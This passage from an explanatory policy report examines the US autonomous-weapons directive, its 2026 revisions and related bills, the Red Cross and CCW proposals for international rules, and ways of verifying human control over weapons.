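The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and specifies that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never firing. It sets no maximum error rate, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

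### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless the armed forces intend to use it in a way that the directive exempts. Four groups of weapons don't need the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment;
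- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again provided they target equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is the hardest to justify. A gun on a crewed ship qualifies only if it intercepts attacks that are too fast or too numerous, which is the usual reason for letting it fire without approval. A gun that protects an uncrewed boat doesn't have to meet that condition, although nobody on the boat is in danger. The "equipment" it targets may also have people inside, since the military term "materiel" normally includes vehicles, ships and aircraft. An uncrewed boat might therefore fire on a crewed one with a weapon that no senior official had reviewed, as long as an operator could stop the weapon.

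The service that wants a weapon appears to make the first decision about whether the weapon is exempt, because the services are responsible for submitting weapons for review. The service must document an exemption before development and again before fielding. The working group can advise the service only on request.

### What the reviewers check

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
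| Officials who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the equipment, tactics and training allow it in practice |
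| Time and area | The weapon can stay within the limits its commander intends, or else stops or asks the operator | Tests assess its performance in realistic conditions |
| Errors | The design and the plan for its use take account of risks to anything that is not a target | Monitoring is in place, and engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

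Formal development starts fairly late. In the largest programmes it begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon decides to engineer a product for military use, and in others it follows the preliminary design review. A laboratory can therefore build an autonomous prototype and test it on a range without senior approval. But sending a prototype into combat counts as fielding, so the second review still applies even if the service calls the drone an experiment.

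A weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially", which matters for drones whose engineers change the software every few weeks. The weapon would fall behind the enemy's countermeasures if every update needed two reviews, but a series of updates that each seemed too small to review could eventually make the software very different from what the officials approved.

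In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define that term or limit how long a waiver lasts. The weapon must still go through testing and legal review. Under the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the notice must be unclassified and must give the weapon covered, the reason for the waiver and the waiver's expected duration. The Pentagon may put further details in a classified annex.

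### When the link fails

The 2012 edition explicitly required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform, if it lost communications, would not select and attack anything that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 edition has no such separate rule, but other provisions lead to nearly the same result.

If designers program a drone to choose a new target after it loses its link, the drone has an autonomous mode and needs senior review. Any weapon that cannot complete its attack within the commander's limits must stop or get further input from the operator, and a drone without a link can only stop because it cannot receive that input. A semi-autonomous drone may therefore continue towards a vehicle that its operator approved before the link failed, but it may not look for another.

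### Human judgment and human approval

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government called "appropriate" a flexible term in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, and said the right level could differ between weapons, types of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats described the standard as deliberately vague for this reason.

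The Congressional Research Service also explains that judgment means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. In an example that Basumallik and colleagues quote from Kelley Sayler, the service's specialist on the subject, a person exercises judgment by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously with no human in the loop.

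The review procedure is mainly for deciding which weapons may select targets without an operator. It would make little sense if the standard required human approval of each target, because no weapon could be allowed to do so.

A flexible standard can cover both a naval gun and a drone over a city, but it is very hard for an outsider to show that a weapon violates it. A munition whose operator makes the last decision an hour before it strikes would meet the standard if reviewers considered that amount of judgment appropriate.

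Pentagon officials often describe the policy in stronger terms. In June 2026 one told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This may accurately describe current practice. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, though it also found no direct denial from the Pentagon.

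The statement misdescribes the rules, because the directive lets officials approve weapons that operate without a human in the loop. The statement also does not specify which decisions are "critical", so the only one could be the decision to launch a munition that then searches for its own targets. The claim about AI is hard to reconcile with the automatic guns on American warships, unless the official did not count their conventional software as AI.

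### One munition, two modes

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition that can circle over a 10-by-10-kilometre area for 30 minutes and recognise truck-mounted rocket launchers. In approval mode, the munition shows each launcher to an operator and waits for a decision. In search mode, it attacks any launcher it finds.

If the Army buys the munition with only the approval mode, the weapon is semi-autonomous, so the Army documents the exemption and the munition goes through ordinary testing and legal review. Adding the search mode changes this, because "any rocket launcher" is a type of target, not a specific group that an operator has selected. The directive also covers weapons with both modes, so the whole munition needs senior review. No exemption applies to this version, because it is lethal and does not defend anything.

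Before formal development, the Army has to explain how a commander will exercise judgment in search mode. It might propose that the commander study recent images of the search area, set the area's boundaries and choose the half hour. The munition would have to disable its warhead and come down if the wind carried it over the boundary or its time ran out. The Army must also account for risks to anything that isn't a launcher. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a launcher, and 50 lorries use the roads during a typical flight. If the errors are independent, the chance of attacking at least one lorry is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent.

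The directive gives no figure for acceptable risk, so the three officials have to decide whether this risk is acceptable. They are also approving a type of weapon rather than a single flight, and after 20 such flights the chance that it has attacked at least one lorry is about 63 per cent.

Before the Army fields the munition, it has to show that the weapon and its crews can perform as promised. Testers should try to fool the software, for instance by draping a lorry to look like a launcher, and engineers must show that they can correct a fault in time. If officials then approve the munition for desert use, the Army cannot use the search mode in a town without another review, because the town would probably differ substantially from the approved surroundings.

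The Army could also buy the approval mode first and add the search mode later. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether the armed forces *intend* the weapon to have an autonomous mode, so the munition could carry all the sensors and computing power needed for the search mode without senior review. Commanders need specific approval to turn it into an autonomous weapon, but during a war the change might require only a software update and a waiver from the deputy secretary.

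### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on joint targeting, the process by which US forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not publish it, and the only public edition dates from 2018. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. The chapter describes an expected move to systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, and adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

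The chapter is a forecast, and doctrine does not override the directive. "Initiates actions" is broader than "fires", since an AI system might initiate an action by sending a drone to photograph a road. But the forecast clearly points away from human approval and towards having a human on the loop, or no human at all. The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide those guidelines.

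The revision also added material on reducing civilian harm. It came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes resulted from a process lasting several years, and it is unclear whether they reflect lessons from the war in Iran.

### The order to revise the directive

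On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the secretary of defence to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives little guidance on what should change. The new text must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit a wider policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment while keeping AI reliable and controllable.

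The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", which a human on the loop can do. Corrective action might even mean changing the software after a wrongful attack. A revised directive could therefore keep the current standard or weaken it considerably and still be consistent with the memorandum.

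Some commanders seem to focus on reliability rather than approval. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). But he said people must be confident it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

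The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive was publicly known in early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. A law from late 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but they may learn of it well before the public does.

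The Pentagon has meanwhile shortened other checks. On 28 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the delivery of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and a service may not repeat another's safety review unless a material change creates new risk. The memo does not change the rules for using these weapons. But many of the weapons are supervised defensive systems that need no senior review, so the legal and safety reviews are among the few checks on them.

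### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for a military command devoted to drones and other robots. A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the new Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo of 30 November requires it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

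The command's approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly. It is also meant to have "service-like authorities", which would presumably let it develop and buy weapons itself. The directive already binds every combatant command, but only one, Special Operations, is on its list of organisations that design weapons and submit them for review. The Pentagon would need to add the new command to that list or make clear which service is responsible for its weapons. Otherwise the command, which is meant to field robots quickly, could dispute who must submit them for review.

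Creating a unified combatant command requires legislation. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would authorise a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. In November, Greenberg Traurig listed that provision among the unresolved differences between the House and Senate bills.

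### Bills to put human judgment into law

A directive is an order within the executive branch. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 edition, and her successors can replace it without a vote in Congress. The president can also order a revision, as Trump did in June. Changing a statute requires both houses of Congress to pass a new one and the president to sign it, unless Congress overrides his veto. A rule requiring human control would therefore be much more likely to survive a change of government or a war if it were in a statute.

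The Senate committee's bill would write much of the current policy into law. It would require that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It would also make the 2023 directive's review process law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it by revising the directive. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

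The bill is stricter than the directive in one respect. It would require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe that enables manual control. If lawmakers apply this requirement to every autonomous weapon, it would rule out a drone with no antenna or other link. But it would require only a human on the loop, not in the loop. It also would not define "appropriate", so officials would retain considerable discretion over the standard even after it became law.

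The committee based its text largely on a bill from Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and added substantial parts of one from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. According to its official title, Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), is meant to establish requirements for human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons.

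Senator Adam Schiff's rival bill defines autonomous weapons much more broadly. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026) classifies a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "identify, select, or engage" targets while no human operator intervenes or is in contact with it. Because of the word "or", a weapon that performs only one of these functions by itself could qualify. Read literally, the definition would include an early Switchblade that lost its radio link in the final dive, even though a person had chosen the target. It would close the gap between approving a target and controlling the attack, but it would also include many ordinary homing missiles, which lawmakers would probably have to exempt.

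No final defence authorization act for fiscal 2027 was publicly known as of early December. The House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212, and an attempt to open debate in the Senate had failed. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and Greenberg Traurig expects Reed to chair the Senate committee. If the bills expire in January, he will be well placed to try again, though Trump could veto the result.

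### Britain, Israel and China

British policy, like American policy, is flexible and doesn't require a human in the loop. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy statement, the Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set before the weapon operates. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. Without definitions like the American ones, it is harder to check whether British forces have such weapons.

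Israel has not published a comparable directive. In 2024, responding to reports about software that helps them find targets, its armed forces said that analysts must independently verify that each proposed target meets the legal definitions and the forces' own restrictions. This requirement applies to a decision-support system, not to weapons that choose targets after launch. The internal orders are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the analysts' check must be or when a commander may shorten it.

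China's clearest official text on autonomous weapons is a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, not an instruction to its own forces. It lists five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons, including the absence of human control throughout the task and the impossibility of stopping the weapon. The wording suggests that a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, in which case an off switch would be enough to keep it outside the category. China has published no known equivalent of the American review procedure, so it is not publicly known who in the Chinese armed forces would have to approve such a weapon.

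## What an international rule would require and how compliance could be checked

Armed forces can rewrite their own rules, and other governments often can't read them. A treaty would be harder to change and could give rivals some way to check on each other. Most proposals follow a two-part model that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Neither part requires a person to approve every strike. The regulated part relies mostly on type approval, one of the four forms of rule described earlier, combined with limits on where and when the weapon operates.

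The best-known version of such a rule comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross. After an inconclusive round of talks in Geneva, its *Autonomous weapons* (2022) called for "prohibiting certain types of autonomous weapon systems and strictly regulating all others".

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as any autonomous weapon that targets people. Spoljaric (2024), in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric to the 'Vienna Conference'*, objected in particular to leaving the use of force to "opaque machine learning algorithms". To protect people from being targeted, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one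 or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC has recommended a set of limits since 2021:

- the weapon attacks only certain types of target, namely objects that are military by nature;
- its users limit the duration, area and scale of its operation, so that a person can still judge a specific attack;
- they use it only in suitable situations, for example where no civilians are present;
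- a person supervises it and can intervene or switch it off in time.

Under the law of war, an object can become a lawful target through its nature, location, purpose or use. Limiting targets to objects that are "military by nature" would allow only the first kind, such as tanks and military radars. A civilian bus that carries troops is a target only because of its use, and it stops being one when the soldiers get off. The ICRC gives this example to show why a weapon that attacks long after launch should not search for buses. The limit would also forbid a drone from searching for propane tanks, as the one in Zaporizhzhia may have done, even if the fuel in a particular tank supplied an army.

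The ICRC gives three reasons for the ban on targeting people. The organization finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police forces might adopt weapons built for war, although human rights law permits them to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire the weapons.

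The first reason also applies to tank crews, since they too can surrender. Under the proposal, an autonomous weapon could attack a tank and kill its crew but could not target the infantry walking beside it. This distinction is easier to defend as a way to reduce errors than as a matter of dignity, because civilians rarely drive tanks, while a civilian and a fighter on foot can look identical on a heat sensor.

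The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because every weapon sometimes fails and the ICRC doesn't set an acceptable error rate. A workable test might be whether users can list in advance the kinds of object the weapon could attack, and have evidence of how often it errs in similar conditions. A weapon that keeps learning after launch would probably fail this test, because its software would no longer be the version the testers examined.

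### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

On 4 September the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus a set of "elements" for a future instrument. They cover any weapon that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded that only the system's capability matters, not its designers' purpose. Coverage under the US directive, by contrast, depends partly on whether the armed forces intend a weapon to have an autonomous mode.

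The elements do not apply when the people planning or carrying out an attack choose its specific target and timing, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) explains. A weapon with a human in the loop therefore generally falls outside them. This gives states a reason to keep an operator, even one who does very little, because a hurried approval might be enough to exempt an attack.

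The central requirement concerns human involvement, and the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the September meetings, both the chair and the Turkish delegate referred instead to "control and human judgment". If the adopted text uses that order, "human" would no longer clearly describe "control", and a state might argue that software can provide it. The change may only be a quirk of drafting.

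States had argued for some time about when a person must exercise this control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair asking whether a person could exercise it indirectly, before the system selects a target. The September elements seem to allow this, since a commander sets limits on area and duration before launch.

If states turned the elements into a treaty, each party would have to do roughly what the last column describes.

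| Subject | Red Cross proposal | September 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | Do not develop or use them | No specific ban; follow the general law of war |
| Unpredictable weapons | Do not develop or use them | No specific ban; take steps to understand the weapon's effects in different circumstances |
| Types of target | Attack only objects that are military by nature | Set appropriate limits |
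| Duration, area and scale | Set limits that let a person judge a specific attack | Set appropriate limits |
| Human control | Supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time | Operate it under a responsible human chain of command, and be able to stop or neutralise it where feasible |
| Machine and operator bias | Covered by the demand for effective supervision | Take measures against biased data and models, and against automation bias |
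| Responsibility | People remain responsible | People remain responsible; a state cannot transfer responsibility to a machine |

The main difference is in the first two rows. The December draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text, according to an ICRC paper that 日本時事新聞 cites. Austria complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

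The remaining duties are vague. "Appropriate" limits could mean half an hour over a desert or a week over a province. Even so, a state that launched a weapon with no time limit would find it hard to claim that it had followed the elements, a difficulty it would not face under the general law of war alone.

Turkey agreed on terms that committed it to very little. Its delegate put on record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, and that the word "must" only reflects duties a state already has. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) had criticized the draft on similar grounds, saying that its first five prohibitions and requirements largely repeated existing law. The statement called for explicit bans on weapons that target people and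 on those that inherently lack meaningful human control.

### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, including China's. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus.

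The resolution is not binding, and some of the 163 states that voted for it may not want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' own tally of states that do, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is much lower. Part of the gap may come from the resolution's wording, since "an instrument" could be a voluntary code. The General Assembly also has many members that don't belong to the CCW.

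The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. It had to decide what the expert group would do next, and governments had proposed very different plans.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
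| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the states settled on "develop". The states could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure.

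The new mandate requires the expert group to write an instrument and recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. In 2023 states had told the group only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group's first session under the new mandate begins on 1 March 2027. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

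Supporters of a treaty got little beyond a deadline one year earlier than the American one. The expert group still decides by consensus, so any member can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028. The mandate does not make opponents more likely to accept one by then.

### The reasons on each side

Austria told the preparatory meeting that states need legal clarity because a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. It added that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. The seven states agreed and wanted to address those disputes in the negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blamed years of stalemate on states that misused the consensus rule, and argued that only a fixed deadline would produce results.

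In August, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president warned on moral grounds that the world was close to letting machines target people autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, that a non-binding document would be easier to update as technology and military practice change, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

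The point about updating is a good argument against writing sensor types or error rates into a treaty, but a weak one against a ban on targeting people, because the meaning of that ban doesn't change when the software improves. The point about speed is also weakened by the American plan, which allowed three years for a first version.

Russia said in September that existing law already applies in full to these weapons and it saw no convincing reason for preventive restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to make it easier to comply with the law. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form it takes. The difficulty is that two states can both claim to obey existing law while disagreeing about whether a weapon may search a town for an hour. If each also decides what counts as human control, neither can show that the other has broken a rule.

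Turkey opposes using the group's work in any way as a step towards a binding treaty, and does not want a duty to share source code or training data. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, and said it supports continuing to develop rules within the CCW. Britain also stressed consensus, and did not say at the preparatory meeting whether the result should be binding.

Japan made the strongest practical objection in a 2024 submission to the UN. It preferred effective rules to legally binding ones, and wanted every state with advanced technology to take part. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so if Japan joined while Russia, China and North Korea stayed out, Japan's weapons would be restricted and theirs would not. Spoljaric answered this kind of objection in general terms in 2024, saying that treaties have influenced government policies and arms manufacturers even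 where some states did not ratify them. That is true of some treaties, but it would do little to help a country whose likely opponents neither join nor change their policies.

### Why counting weapons proves little

States will also hesitate to give up a weapon if they cannot tell whether their rivals have done the same. During the Cold War, American and Soviet negotiators dealt with this by agreeing on what counted as a missile or a launcher, so that each side could check the other's numbers. The later treaty on conventional forces in Europe similarly relied on counting tanks, guns and aircraft.

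Counting weapons does not work as a check on autonomy. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) points out that almost any weapon can have autonomous functions, and that nobody can tell from the outside how far it depends on a person. Parts of an autonomous system may also be spread over several places, so it is unclear what an inspector would count. Sauer wants states to agree on a duty to keep human control rather than on a list of forbidden machines.

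Suppose a state declares 5,000 quadcopters that attack only with an operator's approval. Inspectors visit the depot and count 5,000, each with a camera, a radio and a computer. The next day, engineers install software that lets the drones attack without approval. The count is still correct, but inspectors can no longer use it to predict how the drones will behave.

Inspecting the software wouldn't solve the verification problem either. A state that shares its code gives away the weapon's weaknesses, since an enemy who knows what the program looks for can learn to fool it. Inspectors would also need proof that the drones in the field run the code they examined. Secure chips can identify which program is loaded, but the inspected state makes or buys those chips and could tamper with them. Inspectors would also have to repeat the process after every software update.

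The September definition makes this harder because it depends on what a system can do. A drone with the right hardware might need only a software update to meet the definition. If states count such drones as autonomous weapons, the category will include a large share of modern drones. If they don't, a state can comply while keeping the update ready on a server.

### National weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) already requires each party to determine, before a new weapon reaches the battlefield, whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Turkey is not a party either, and said in September that it would conduct reviews only in line with its own obligations.

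A review can catch problems. Lawyers can ask for test results, refuse to approve a weapon for use in towns, or insist on a time limit. The GGE on LAWS draft would also have states repeat the review after any change that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. Repeating the review matters more for a drone than for a rifle, which behaves the same way after ten years in service.

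Reviews are a weak means of verification, though, because the state reviews its own weapon, usually in secret, and need not disclose the result. Few states are known to have a regular review procedure. The draft only encouraged governments to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Reviews help a government that acts in good faith make fewer mistakes, but its rivals learn almost nothing from them.

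States could improve on this without revealing code. A government could publish its review procedure, the environments for which it approved a weapon, and the limits on duration and area that its lawyers required. Other states could then compare a strike with the published limits, and a breach would be obvious if, for example, a munition approved only for the open sea hit a town.

### Tamper-evident records of human approval

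The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a different approach in 2013, in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Instead of proving that a weapon cannot act alone, a state would keep evidence that a person controlled it each time it was used. A simple version of the scheme would work like this:

1. The control station stores what the operator saw, the target they approved and the time of approval.
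2. A program computes a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed even one frame of the video.
3. The armed force immediately sends the hash, but not the record, to an international body.
4. If somebody later questions the strike, the armed force hands over the record. Inspectors compute the hash again and compare it with the one they hold.

Outsiders can't learn anything about the strike from the hash, so the armed force keeps its secrets unless there is an inquiry. The scheme also withstands jamming better than a recorder on the drone, because the approval is stored at the operator's end. But the record can't show what the drone did after the link failed.

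A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the armed force sent the code, but not that the record was true to begin with. A program could issue the approvals and log a fictitious operator, or a real operator could approve everything without looking. Inspectors might notice some of this from the approval times, for instance if one person appears to have approved a target every two seconds for six hours.

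A dishonest state could also leave its autonomous strikes out of the log. Inspectors should start from the damage and ask for the matching record, instead of choosing from the records the state offers. If a state has no record for 10 per cent of its strikes and inspectors ask about 20 strikes chosen at random, they have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, chance of finding at least one gap. A gap wouldn't prove that a machine chose the target, because control stations can also burn or lose data, but it would be much harder to explain many gaps concentrated in one type of drone that way.

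The scheme depends on states agreeing to it, and Russia and Ukraine seem very unlikely to send hashes to Geneva during the war. It would be more realistic to start with allies who already share targeting information, or with exports, where a seller could make record-keeping a condition of sale.

### Inspection after an incident

Investigators who reach a strike site can learn some things without the attacker's cooperation, because the wreckage may contain an antenna, a computer and stored images. The Ukrainian investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the targeting code because the drone's computer was unencrypted. Encryption is easy to add, so a state with something to hide would use it.

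Self-destruction, one of the safety measures in the December draft, could destroy this evidence because it also destroys the drone's computer. The draft lists self-deactivation and self-neutralisation as other ways to stop a weapon, and all three reduce the danger from a drone that loses its way. Requiring a drone to disable its warhead and leave the rest intact would be better for verification.

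Physical evidence is better at revealing a violation than at confirming compliance. If a treaty required a human on the loop, a munition with neither an antenna nor a fibre-optic cable would violate it, whatever its software did. An antenna proves little, because nobody can tell from it whether an operator was watching or whether the drone waited for an answer. Under a rule that only prohibits weapons from choosing their own targets, even a missing antenna would be ambiguous, as it was in Zaporizhzhia.

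Investigators also need access. The draft elements required only that states have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents, so a military would investigate its own attacks. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of another member at short notice, and the landmine treaty lets its members send a fact-finding mission. States do not appear to have used either power, probably because a government that asks for an inspection may expect one in return. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the public record does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

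### Limits that outsiders can see

Some limits on a weapon are physical, and outsiders can check them without reading any code. A munition whose battery lasts 30 minutes at 30 metres a second cannot travel more than 54 kilometres, and one that explodes on impact can attack only once. A gun bolted to a ship or a base cannot move into a town by itself. A state could promise that every weapon able to select its own targets would have short endurance or a fixed mounting, and captured or exported examples would provide some evidence of whether it kept the promise.

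These physical limits address duration, area and scale, the parts of the Red Cross proposal that depend least on software. They do not show what the weapon will attack within its range. An engineer can also quickly fit a larger battery, and armed forces want long range for good military reasons. Physical limits would therefore be more convincing for defensive systems, which don't need to travel, than for attack drones.

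### Landmines and blinding lasers as precedents

Two existing treaties show what states can achieve with little or no outside inspection. In 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. It had 111 parties in May 2026, including the United States, Russia and China. It has no inspectors, but armies have largely complied.

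Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons like this example because the ban came early. But armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, because they had other ways to disable soldiers and could still use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs. Autonomy has far more military value, as Sauer acknowledges. The protocol also depends on what a laser is designed to do, which is the kind of test the expert group refused to adopt in September. It may also be too late for an early ban. Reuters wrote in August that nobody was known to have used fully autonomous weapons against people, but that is hard to reconcile with reports of autonomous attacks in Ukraine since 2024.

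The landmine treaty is closer in substance. It bans anti-personnel mines that are exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, wording that the ICRC now proposes to reuse for autonomous weapons. The ban does not cover mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, because a person chooses the moment. Some devices, such as the Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, can be set off by either a tripwire or a soldier's switch. The treaty forbids using the tripwire but permits the switch, so states have already accepted a rule that depends on whether a soldier sets off the weapon rather than on the hardware. They have also faced the same problem of proving compliance, and some report that they have removed the tripwire fittings from their Claymores.

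Mines are easier to verify in other ways. Inspectors can count stockpiled mines, and members have destroyed more than 55 million of them. Minefields also stay in the ground as evidence. Autonomous software leaves no stockpile, and an owner who deletes it can restore it from a copy in minutes.

The landmine treaty is also an example of how states can get around the consensus rule. When CCW members agreed only on restrictions short of a ban in 1996, Canada and other governments moved the talks elsewhere, and 122 states signed a ban the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Russia has since laid mines across much of Ukraine, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty because they fear Russia.

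If the expert group fails in 2028, the states that want a protocol could leave the CCW in the same way. They would probably get clearer prohibitions, including the ban on targeting people, but lose the countries that build many of the weapons. European governments near Russia might hesitate to join because they have just abandoned a similar ban on a much simpler weapon.

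## How well human reviewers catch machine errors

Requiring human approval prevents wrongful attacks only if reviewers notice when the machine is wrong. Some reviewers notice most errors and others very few, and a simple model shows how much this difference affects the number of wrongful attacks prevented.

### A model of review

Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong, for instance because a "launcher" is a lorry. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors leaves 20 wrong strikes, and one who catches 30 per cent leaves 70. Reviewers also reject some correct strikes, and the table uses an assumed rate of 10 per cent for both reviewers.

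| Reviewer | Wrong strikes | Correct strikes | Correct targets rejected | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 20 | 810 | 90 | 2.4% |
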